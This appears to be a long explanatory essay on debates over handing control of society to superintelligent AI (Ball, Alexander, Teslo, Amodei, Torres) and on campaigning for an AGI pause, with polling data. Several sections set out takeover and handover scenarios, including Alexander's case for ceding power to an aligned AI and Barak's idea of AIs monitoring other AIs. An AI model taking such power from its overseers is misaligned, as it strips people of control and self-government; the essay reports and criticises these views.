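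A law could require human checks at every company, so that careful firms wouldn't lose business to careless ones. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, favours deliberate pauses for human judgement, which she calls "strategic friction". But she warns in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* that people lose skills they don't practise. A checker who no longer understands the work may approve everything. A national law also wouldn't bind foreign competitors, so Ball's argument faces the same difficulty as a pause.

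Owners might let AI run their companies and still keep meaningful control of the economy if they could enforce their right to the profits. Most shareholders already leave management to others, but they rely on courts and police to enforce their rights, and Ball thinks AI could weaken those institutions too. He argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state with automated forces and revenue from data centres might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. In comments to CBS News, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", compares such a state to an oil state. Governments funded by oil don't depend on most of their citizens' taxes, and they tend to be authoritarian.

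Ball doesn't think this is certain. He points out that someone who had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is decent evidence that believers in the consensus expected change too soon, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about the eventual outcome, because employers may keep people on only until AI can work without their help. Ball concedes that if autonomous companies start to outcompete companies run by humans, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

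The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his aim but says the only reason he gives for valuing human control is that humans built civilisation. It also objects to his remedies. By its account, he would consider restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which could leave OpenAI and a handful of others with a monopoly. This is a serious objection, because if five executives controlled AI and nobody else had a say, most people would not be governing themselves.

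### Why some people would hand over control

The writer Scott Alexander shares the fear of automated armies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues in *Against Against Handover* that once AI replaces workers and soldiers, whoever commands the AI can seize power, and an elected president could do it as easily as a general. He concludes that relying on the good intentions of the humans in charge becomes more and more dangerous, and that it might be safer to give some of that power to an AI that nobody can order to stage a coup.

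He also says a state is a service provider. He thinks cities should use robots to collect rubbish if robots do it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently if robots can legislate better. He distinguishes this from "true successionism", in which AIs kill humans or ignore their interests. He calls that very bad.

The comparison with rubbish collection overlooks that a city can dismiss collectors who do poor work, whereas nobody could dismiss a superintelligence that controlled the army. Most of Alexander's everyday examples involve handing over tasks that people can take back, which is a much smaller step than handing over the power to take anything back.

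In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) criticises "God", the strongest of the five versions that Alexander discusses. In that version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, and where the rest of humanity gets to consent. She thinks people could end up being kept in comfort in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Alexander might reply that most people have little influence over their civilisation today, but they do have some and can hope to gain more.

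Teslo's most interesting evidence is a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab. He told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but couldn't see any alternative once superintelligence exists, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. She was struck by how resigned he sounded about something he was helping to build.

### The accusation against Anthropic

On 25 November, Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources said some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei share the belief that humans "will and should" hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

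Saying that AI will have "some decision-making power" is very different from saying that it should, and the phrase could mean almost anything. Zvi says he gives AI some whenever he lets Claude, Anthropic's model, write code for him. He also thinks "top AI executives" here largely means OpenAI. Rivals, including Ball's employer, have an obvious interest in the story. However, Ball says his views are his own, and his argument about competition applies to OpenAI's products as much as to Anthropic's.

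Amodei replied almost at once that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to AI. Zvi finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The nearest thing to a counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, and he doubts that it reflected Amodei's views.

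The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes two earlier remarks that the Anthropic chief didn't address. In February he said that in some "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. The first remark seems to be about tasks, and the second is a forecast, so neither shows that he wants AI to govern. But the forecast suggests he has thought a handover likely, and someone who expects one while building the technology should explain to the public how to avoid it.

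His main defence is that his critics confuse governing people with doing jobs such as driving cars or designing drugs. The distinction is sensible, but Ball argues that people gradually lose control as AI takes over jobs. If AI writes the first drafts of laws, briefs ministers and runs the companies they regulate, elected politicians may keep their titles but have little power. Amodei does accept some limits. He says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. But the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September.

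Amodei accuses rivals of the same inconsistency. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called losing all control of the future in return for a cancer cure "a terrible sales pitch", and Alexandr Wang of Meta says nobody should be okay with a handover. In CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei calls some of this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" by companies that keep releasing more capable automation. This criticism has merit, but it also applies to Anthropic.

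Zvi concludes that the companies have no real plan. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, rejects handover, and so does Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who hopes that trusted AIs can monitor other AIs and restrain dangerous ones. Barak's approach would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and Zvi says he doesn't know a good way to set one. Zvi considers every alternative to handover worse, except not building superintelligence. That view seems too strong while researchers are still looking for other options, but nobody in this debate has described a stable world in which superintelligence exists and people reliably control it.

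### Expecting, accepting and wanting

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three attitudes to a handover as one.

| Attitude | Example | What should change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting it | Musk, who has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors" | Evidence that people can keep control |
| Accepting it as the least bad outcome | The lab employee whom Teslo met | A safe alternative, such as a pause that others would join |
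| Wanting it | Alexander, if the AI is fully aligned | Evidence that nobody can verify alignment, or that people value self-government for its own sake |

Predicting a handover can also help cause it. If every lab believes a handover is coming whatever it does, none has much reason to hold back. Teslo told a reporter, in remarks that Zvi quotes, that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. These people expect a handover and may be helping to cause it, but they would probably welcome a law that prevented it.

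### Torres's charge against both camps

In Truthdig, Torres argues that accelerationists want a posthuman civilisation, and that so do many of the longtermists and transhumanists who warn about extinction, though the two sides disagree about how fast to develop AI. Those who warn about extinction define humanity broadly, so they can promise to prevent human extinction while expecting *Homo sapiens* to disappear. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". On this reading, Musk's quarrel with Page was only about what should replace humans.

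The evidence against Musk has grown since. He founded Neuralink partly to help people merge with AI, and Teslo quotes him as saying that superintelligence reaching other stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

The case against Ord is weaker. He writes about "us" being transformed, which could mean people choosing to change over many generations. Torres adds the assumption that posthumans would marginalise or eliminate anyone who didn't change, arguing that nobody would keep an inferior species around. That might happen, but Ord doesn't call for it, and a person can hope for wiser descendants without wanting anyone to be eliminated. Alexander makes a similar objection about handoverists, saying that critics group them with people who would let AI kill everyone.

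Accelerationists deny the charge too. An e/acc newsletter answered "No" to the question of whether it wanted to get rid of humans, and Garry Tan wrote that e/acc means more humans as well as more AIs. Torres suspects that this is marketing, and cites other statements from the movement that show less attachment to humans. That suspicion is reasonable for leaders who have made both kinds of statement, but harder to justify for followers who have made only the friendly kind.

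*Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a newsletter essay, makes a milder criticism. It traces one side of Washington's AI debate to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the other to Nick Land, and complains that both imagine AI as a god that will be either good or evil, which leaves out people who see AI as a social and cultural technology. The writer still leans towards the side that wants regulation, so someone can dislike the shared picture and still take a position on how fast AI should develop.

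Even where Torres is right that the two camps share an aim, their policies are not equivalent. Two people who would both welcome posthuman descendants in a thousand years may disagree completely about whether to risk everyone's life in the next five years. But voters who join a campaign against extinction are entitled to ask its leaders whether they intend to save the human species or its posthuman descendants.

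### How common these views are

Nobody knows how many people in the industry hold any of these views. Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", but she had come from a meeting of people invited to discuss it, and Faggella told Carson it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. She also lists Altman among the powerful people who have "come on board", but her evidence is a post in which he boasts to Guillaume Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is about speed, not replacing humanity.

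Teslo's impression is that successionism is uncommon and most people want humanity to survive, but that handoverism is alarmingly common. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. Her estimate and Samuel's are useful as personal impressions, but neither could support a percentage.

A proper survey would randomly sample staff from every frontier lab and guarantee anonymity, since employees may fear for their jobs or shares. Researchers would ask separately how likely a handover of control to AI is, whether it would be the least bad outcome once superintelligence exists, and whether people should choose it if they could safely stay in control. In questions about succession, they would have to specify whether the machines are conscious, whether anyone now alive dies, and whether humanity has agreed. They should ask the general public the same questions, since the public would have to live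 under whatever the labs build.

The survey would also need most people to answer. Suppose researchers contact 1,000 employees, 400 reply, and 80 of those (20 per cent) favour a handover. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the other 600 agree, to 68 per cent, if all of them do.

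## The case for organising the public against AGI development

So far the public has had little say in whether companies build AGI. Holly Elmore, who began organising AI protests in 2023 and now leads PauseAI US, borrows a distinction from animal welfare campaigns between the "inside game" and the "outside game". The inside game is working within companies and governments, for example by testing a laboratory's models or advising officials, and the outside game is using public pressure to make those institutions change. Elmore thinks people worried about AI have relied almost entirely on the inside game, partly because most of the public dismissed the subject as science fiction until ChatGPT appeared.

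PauseAI, which is a separate organisation from PauseAI US, made a similar case in 2026 when it appealed for money, and one of its supporters had done so in 2024. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If companies go on building AGI as they do now, the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable.
2. Companies and the experts who work with them won't stop by themselves.
3. Politicians could stop them, and will act when enough voters care.
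4. Most of the public already leans towards caution.
5. Organisers can turn that caution into pressure that politicians notice.
6. A pause is a demand that people can understand and support.
7. Therefore people who worry about AGI should help to organise the public behind a pause.

In autumn 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for the *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles came to agree that pausing was better than not pausing, but he found politics so chaotic that he couldn't tell whether campaigning for a pause would help or backfire.

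### How much risk is too much

Many people think the risk from AGI is low, or that nobody knows how high it is. Even opponents of the race disagree about how much risk would be acceptable. The PauseAI supporter who wrote in 2024 would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model, given the benefits. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800,000 deaths per model, and one reader called it "wild" to accept so many. Another reader would support a pause only if the total risk from AI were above one in three, and even then with caveats.

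One person in the same discussion put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1 per cent. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and humanity has survived, but there was a 99 per cent chance of that even if the estimate was right, so experience so far is little help in judging the risk.

Elmore argues that when a risk is unknown, developers should have to show that AI is safe before they build it. She thinks it "bizarre" that critics have to prove it dangerous instead. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made a similar argument in the US Senate on 2 December 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him saying that there would be an uproar in Congress if a manufacturer sold a toy that killed children, and that health inspectors would close a restaurant whose food made people ill.

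Miles thinks this is the wrong rule for most technology, including most AI. Like the accelerationists, he thinks that people can usually fix a product's faults after its release, and that demanding proof first would leave many problems unsolved for longer. But he makes an exception for AGI, which might deliver 50 years of new technology in one year and might pursue its own aims instead of people's.

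Elmore demands proof that advanced AI is safe, but she isn't sure there is any safe way to get it. If there isn't, her rule amounts to a permanent ban. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by setting a level of risk they will accept. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of any one airliner system to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from tests of parts and decades of flights. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for AGI, which is a reason for caution but also means that campaigners can't say exactly when a pause should end.

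### Whether companies will stop by themselves

In August 2026 Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, quoting their own safety pledges and asking them to pause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). Since then the companies have slowed a little. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve that model's successors. Common Dreams overstates these delays when it says that Anthropic is "halting development".

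*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that the length of task AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, so the six-week delay is only about a third of one doubling period. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that more careful companies wouldn't be at "a competitive disadvantage". Their call supports the second premise, since it implies that companies won't hold back for long unless their rivals have to do the same.

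People trying to improve AI safety from the inside have worried that protests would undermine their efforts. Companies might refuse to work with safety researchers if others in the field were protesting outside their offices. One reader of Elmore's case wondered whether Microsoft executives would have signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction if protests had begun six months earlier.

Elmore replies that in animal welfare, confrontation helps the people who negotiate. The Humane League negotiates with meat companies but also protests against them, and more radical activists break into farms at night to film the animals. A company that fears those activists has more reason to make a deal with the moderates. She expects the same of AI. Evaluators now worry that companies will shut them out, but under enough public pressure companies might beg evaluators to inspect their models. She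 also thinks that when safety researchers take jobs at AI companies, the public may conclude that the danger isn't serious, because most people don't expect anyone to help build a technology they believe could kill everyone.

The comparison with farming is imperfect because an egg company can give its hens more space and still sell eggs, whereas a pause would stop an AI company from making the product its investors are paying for. The AI company may therefore fight the whole movement instead of dealing with its moderates. But the fear that protests will ruin relations with AI companies also seems exaggerated. After three years of protests, Anthropic and OpenAI still promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators in, although the Hugging Face attack probably influenced that decision more than the protests did.

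### What a legislator gains or loses by acting

80,000 Hours thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise. The difficulty is making it a priority. PauseAI says that at its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Elsewhere in its appeal, PauseAI makes the stronger claim that a member "could not act" without such support. It concludes that better briefings wouldn't have helped, because Bricmont already agreed.

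An invented example shows how organisers might change such a politician's decision. Suppose a legislator represents 200,000 voters, and 140,000 of them want AI companies to slow down. She agrees with them and is thinking of sponsoring a bill for a pause. If she does, an industry group will run advertisements against her, and she will lose 1,000 votes. Without organisers, only one in 1,000 of the people who agree with her would change their vote because of AI, so she would gain 140 votes, for a net loss of 860.

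Now suppose organisers work in her district for a year and raise that share to one in 100. She would gain 1,400 votes and still lose 1,000. The 140,000 people would hold the same opinion of AI as before, but more of them would vote on it.

Organisers can also make it politically risky to do nothing. 80,000 Hours says politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had a clear chance to prevent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious AI disaster before the next election, and that a politician would lose 10,000 votes if it happened and people knew she had ignored warnings. That is an average loss of 500 votes. If nobody organised, few people would know that anyone had warned her.

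| | She sponsors the bill | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No organised constituency | Loses 860 votes | Loses almost none |
| Organised constituency | Gains 400 votes | Loses 500 votes on average |

She breaks even on the bill itself when about 0.7 per cent of the voters who agree with her would change their vote over it. But if the industry organises too, spending more on advertisements, and she loses 2,000 votes as a result, organisers have to raise that share to 1.4 per cent.

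Legislators worry about more than votes. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, used to work in finance, where fund managers who lose money keep their clients only if everyone else loses money too. Politicians also find it safer to be wrong when others are wrong with them. A visible movement makes it less embarrassing for legislators to talk about extinction, even if they hold safe seats.

Politicians can't see how strongly their voters feel, so they judge partly by who gets in touch. When a PauseAI volunteer in Australia first met a politician's staff, they told him no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys had found widespread worry. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of US congressional staff say a constituent's visit or personal email would help sway an undecided member. Staff were describing their own offices, though, and the surveys don't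 show how many members change their votes.

The PauseAI supporter's 2024 essay held up the American sugar industry as a model of political organising. It quoted a politician who casually insulted a sugar lobbyist and then took angry calls for five weeks, including from mayors and from people who made pumps and boxes for the industry. But those callers had jobs to lose. A person who campaigns against AGI makes only a tiny difference to their own chance of survival, so most people are tempted to leave it to others. AI companies are in the sugar industry's position, and their opponents will find it hard to organise as effectively unless they also recruit people with something immediate to lose, such as actors or translators.

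Governments can also act without a movement behind them. PauseAI admits that moratoria on human cloning didn't need one. But it argues, correctly, that companies and governments want AI far more than they ever wanted cloned people. It adds that a measure that depends on one leader's opinion can disappear as soon as the leader changes, whereas one with public support is harder to reverse.

Sanders shows how a legislator can use public opinion. In his December speech he demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He mentioned votes against data centres and told his colleagues that "our job is to represent ordinary Americans", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. But his example is weak evidence that voters influence politicians, because he won a six-year term in 2024 and has attacked large corporations throughout his career. Representative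 Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who faces voters every two years, is slightly better evidence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that she called for a pause and a permanent ban after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced bills to do this, but both were still in committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January 2027. Even if Congress passed it, President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September, could veto it.

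### From worry to pressure

Polls in several countries find that most people want AI developed more carefully, but 80,000 Hours concedes that AI isn't yet one of their main concerns. The data-centre votes that Sanders mentioned are doubtful evidence of opposition to AGI. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres in November. Landes counts about 33 out of roughly 45, and says people voted mainly over electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. People who voted for those reasons may not object to a company building superintelligence somewhere else.

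PauseAI's own record is better evidence of what organisers can do with a little money. It says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, has groups in more than 15 countries, and receives about 200 volunteer applications a month. In its first joint campaign, 12 national groups sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Its German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. About 300 people joined its march through London in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest until then. Eight members of the European Parliament came to its conference that month. PauseAI says the conference led Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's chief negotiators on the EU's AI Act, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability.

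This is a lot of activity for $600,000, but it includes few results. Benifei's suggestion is the only change in policy thinking on the list, and only PauseAI says that its conference caused it. PauseAI also says that marchers who had joined the London protest over present-day harms came to agree on the demand for a pause at an assembly afterwards. But one participant saw nobody change their mind, and said that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes another march in November as drawing "hundreds", so it isn't clear that the crowds are growing.

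PauseAI and 80,000 Hours also disagree about how to contact politicians. PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute, and it thinks politicians pay more attention to the number of messages than to the quality of the writing. 80,000 Hours says that form letters count for much less and that people should write their own. The Australian volunteer spent about six hours on his first email. A legislator can infer from the effort behind such a letter that the writer cares. When messages are easier to send, more people send them, but each one is weaker evidence that its sender cares.

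Most of this pressure is also in the wrong countries. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, but PauseAI has no groups in China and leaves the United States to PauseAI US. PauseAI volunteers reply that other governments can press the American and Chinese governments to negotiate. A potential donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American legislators instead of Australian ones, but said he had no evidence for the number.

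### Whether the money would do more good in research

PauseAI said in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October, and that it needed about $1 million a year to grow as planned. A donor could spend that on alignment research instead. Elmore thinks advocacy competes with research less than it seems to, because it needs different skills and mostly relies on volunteers. She hadn't worked on AI safety until she began campaigning. But the same donors often fund both organisers and research, so they still have to choose between them.

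Whether it is better to fund alignment research or push for a delay depends on how much time is left. Suppose superintelligence is four years away, and a donation would add a quarter more alignment researchers and make the work go proportionally faster. If the problem would otherwise take five years to solve, the researchers would now solve it in four, just in time. If it would otherwise take ten, they would still need eight, so the donation would achieve nothing without a delay of at least four years. Without the donation, the delay would have to last at least six.

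Miles argued in the dialogue with Elmore that technology usually changes society more than campaigners do. Reliable contraception may have done more for women than protest, and meat substitutes may end factory farming when they become cheaper than meat. Even then, he said, campaigners help to win money for the research. Elmore agreed with most of this but thought there were still easy gains that everyone else had overlooked. She also pointed out that a pause needs campaigners for only a limited time, until researchers have made AGI safe. Her argument is strongest if researchers use that time well.

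### When other people take over the movement

Organising public anger can have results the organisers didn't intend. Critics of PauseAI compare it to the movement that led Congress to create the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railways. The railways may later have used the commission to limit competition among themselves. Similarly, AI companies might set up a safety panel that banned everyone else's research but allowed their own. Political rivals could also use the movement to attack American companies while China continued developing AI.

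PauseAI says its structure protects it. Every national group agrees to the same demand and code of conduct, and the central organisation can take away a group's right to use the name. These rules may restrain its own groups, but they give PauseAI no control over what legislators do with the public's anger. Its better reply is that anger about AI is growing anyway, and that other people will use it if nobody organises the public around safety.

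The wider coalition includes many people whose main worry isn't extinction. Teachers, actors, church groups and parents' organisations have joined PauseAI and ControlAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. The environmental group Food & Water Watch is collecting signatures for the Sanders bill through its petition *Congress*. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of its new members are much less concerned about extinction than about other problems with AI. This gives politicians more voters to consider, but some of those voters might be satisfied with help for artists or fewer data centres.

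A critic of mass campaigns pointed to environmentalism, which had good science on its side and still opposed nuclear power, a low-carbon source of energy. He thought experts inside governments and think tanks did better on complicated subjects. The supporter who wrote the 2024 essay answered that governments had done little about experts' careful warnings of pandemics before Covid. Both examples are fair. Experts can be right and still have no effect without public support, but a public movement also needs experts, because without them it can have a large effect in the wrong direction.

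### Whether "pause" is too blunt

Elmore accepts that a slogan short enough for a placard leaves out most of what an AI law would have to contain. She thinks campaigners should supply the spirit of the law and leave the wording to legislators, who will rewrite it anyway. She wants slogans that are hard to misunderstand in a dangerous way. "Align AI" might lead people to support work that also makes AI more powerful, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. When she led a protest asking Meta not to share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, she thought the message was simple. Many people misunderstood it, and someone on Twitter even implied that it was racist towards foreign companies.

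Some critics object to the policy as well as the wording. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024) collected several objections. Marcus Abramovitch answered that nearly all regulation slows AI down, but that most of it also has other benefits. Mandatory tests that try to make a model misbehave before release can uncover its flaws, and security standards make it harder to steal. He thought a pause would only cause delay, and that governments were very unlikely to agree to one.

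He is right that those measures have benefits of their own. But another participant replied that they matter only if a company has to stop when its model fails, and a test with no consequences may indeed change nothing. A law could require tests and halt any company whose model fails them. That would be harder to turn into a slogan than "pause AI", but people who had marched for a pause could support it.

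Someone could sincerely want a pause and still object to the scope, duration and penalties in the Sanders bill, all of which a slogan leaves open. Landes says the pause would apply to any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the amount used for the best models of 2023, until a new federal department had set up a safety review. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison.

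### Campaigning without certainty

Miles was uncomfortable about shouting for a policy he wasn't sure of. At the Meta protest, he carried a sign that said only "Careful Now". He told Elmore that he thought any particular AI policy had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse, so demanding one felt almost dishonest. Elmore replied that campaigners push in a direction and don't have to know the exact destination, and that a statement can be true without being specific.

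Her reply is mostly right. A policy with a 20 per cent chance of doing harm is still worth supporting if the harm would be less than four times as large as the benefit. Doctors honestly recommend treatments with worse odds. Advocating a pause would be dishonest only if its advocates claimed it was certain to work.

Miles's deeper worry was that campaigning can distort how campaigners think. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the work, and politics to mud wrestling. He thought people who argue to win may choose a phrase because it is persuasive, forget that this was the reason, and end up believing it. Elmore thought he was exaggerating how easily this happens. She had taken up campaigning because nobody else would, and had found it too hard and thankless to drift into.

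But she also told him that she wasn't very concerned if people came away with a view of AI biased towards danger, because her priority was to warn them. That is reasonable if the only aim is to raise an alarm, but less so for a movement that wants the public to make a choice, since people who hear only about the dangers can't weigh them against the diseases that AI might cure. Miles ended the conversation still unwilling to campaign himself, but glad that someone would. He had also begun to suspect that people like him avoided politics partly out of distaste rather than for good reasons.

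### The right to decide

A second argument for organising the public would apply even if AGI were certain not to kill anyone. AGI could do nearly all the work that people are now paid for and change how they live, learn and govern themselves. People are entitled to a say in decisions that would transform their lives, and a few companies are deciding to build AGI without asking them. Elmore counts this among the reasons for a pause. Some people don't want such a large change, and she thinks they shouldn't have to persuade an expert that they are being rational.

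Sanders makes the same point more angrily. In October he wrote in *The Atlantic* that a handful of billionaires must not be allowed to replace humanity, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his essay. The democratic argument applies even if their plans are good. A town's residents could reasonably object if a stranger rebuilt their houses without permission, even if the new houses were better.

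Accelerationists can answer that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, and that people approve of AI by choosing to use it. But using a chatbot isn't consent to AGI. A customer may like today's product and still not want the company to spend her money on building a machine that could take her job, and cancelling her subscription won't protect that job. The precedents are a stronger argument, because some very useful technologies would have arrived late or not at all if every new one had needed a vote. Supporters of the democratic argument therefore have to explain why AGI is different. Their best reason is that companies are trying to build something that can replace people in almost everything they do, and that it may be impossible to undo.

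Majorities can also wrong minorities. Healthy voters might choose a pause that lasts longer than a dying patient has to live. Democracies make decisions like this whenever they set a health budget or decide how long to test a drug, and few people think patients alone should make them. But the majority owes patients a serious hearing, which is another reason for campaigners to be honest about the harm a pause would do.

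It is also unclear whose vote should count. If Americans voted to build AGI, nobody in Kenya or Belgium would have consented to it, and if Americans voted to stop it, people in poorer countries might lose benefits they wanted. No world electorate exists. A treaty among many governments would come closer to a global vote than a decision by a few companies would, although some of those governments don't answer to their own voters.

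The democratic argument applies to campaigners as well. If a well-informed public wanted AGI, the argument would support building it, and opponents would have to go back to arguing that it is dangerous. A vote to wait still has the advantage that Congress can repeal a ban if the next generation of voters wants AGI, whereas voters who regret building a superintelligence may not be able to get rid of it.

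## What polls and protests show so far

Campaigners who want AI slowed say that most people already agree with them, and on the question of speed, most Americans do. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults on 24–28 September 2026, and 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) adds that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans were worried about the pace, as were 70 per cent of people under 30 and 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over.

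Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's alarming news, including the July attack on Hugging Face. In May, 71 per cent said so in a poll by The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The September poll used a different sample, so the two polls don't show that people calmed down in between.

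Questions that pollsters repeat word for word measure changes in opinion more reliably. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited, compared with 50 and 10 per cent a year earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68 per cent of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 65 per cent in the spring. Even among heavy users of AI, 63 per cent thought so, which is a problem for accelerationists who treat using AI as a form of consent. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust companies "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025.

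Opinion seems to have moved only slightly after July too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 per cent in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could explain the three-point difference.

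### How the wording changes the answer

Support for a pause is highest when the question includes a condition that is hard to object to. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. The institute reports that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A larger share, 73 per cent, supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which is not a pause.

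Data for Progress, a polling firm, described the Sanders–Casar bill to over 1,300 likely voters just after its sponsors announced it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. But the bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so people who wanted only one of these could not say so.

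Reuters/Ipsos asked a vaguer question, whether it would be good or bad to slow AI development. Only 55 per cent said good, 13 per cent said bad, and 32 per cent weren't sure or didn't answer. By comparison, 7 per cent took no side on the Sanders–Casar bill. Many people without a settled view probably say yes when a pollster describes a proposal that sounds sensible.

Support for a pause falls further when the question also mentions the benefits of continuing development. The polling firm Public First (not the American political network of the same name) surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and its makers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the significant benefits. Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country chose the pause, and between 31 and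 40 per cent chose to continue, according to Інше ТВ. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same poll, says that a majority wants a pause, but the share was barely a majority in Britain, at 51 per cent, and fell short of one in Germany, at 45 per cent.

For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and tested the effect of wording. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 per cent when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Voters also preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban on advanced AI by 66 per cent to 21.

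| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | A pause on advanced AI plus a ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
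| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |

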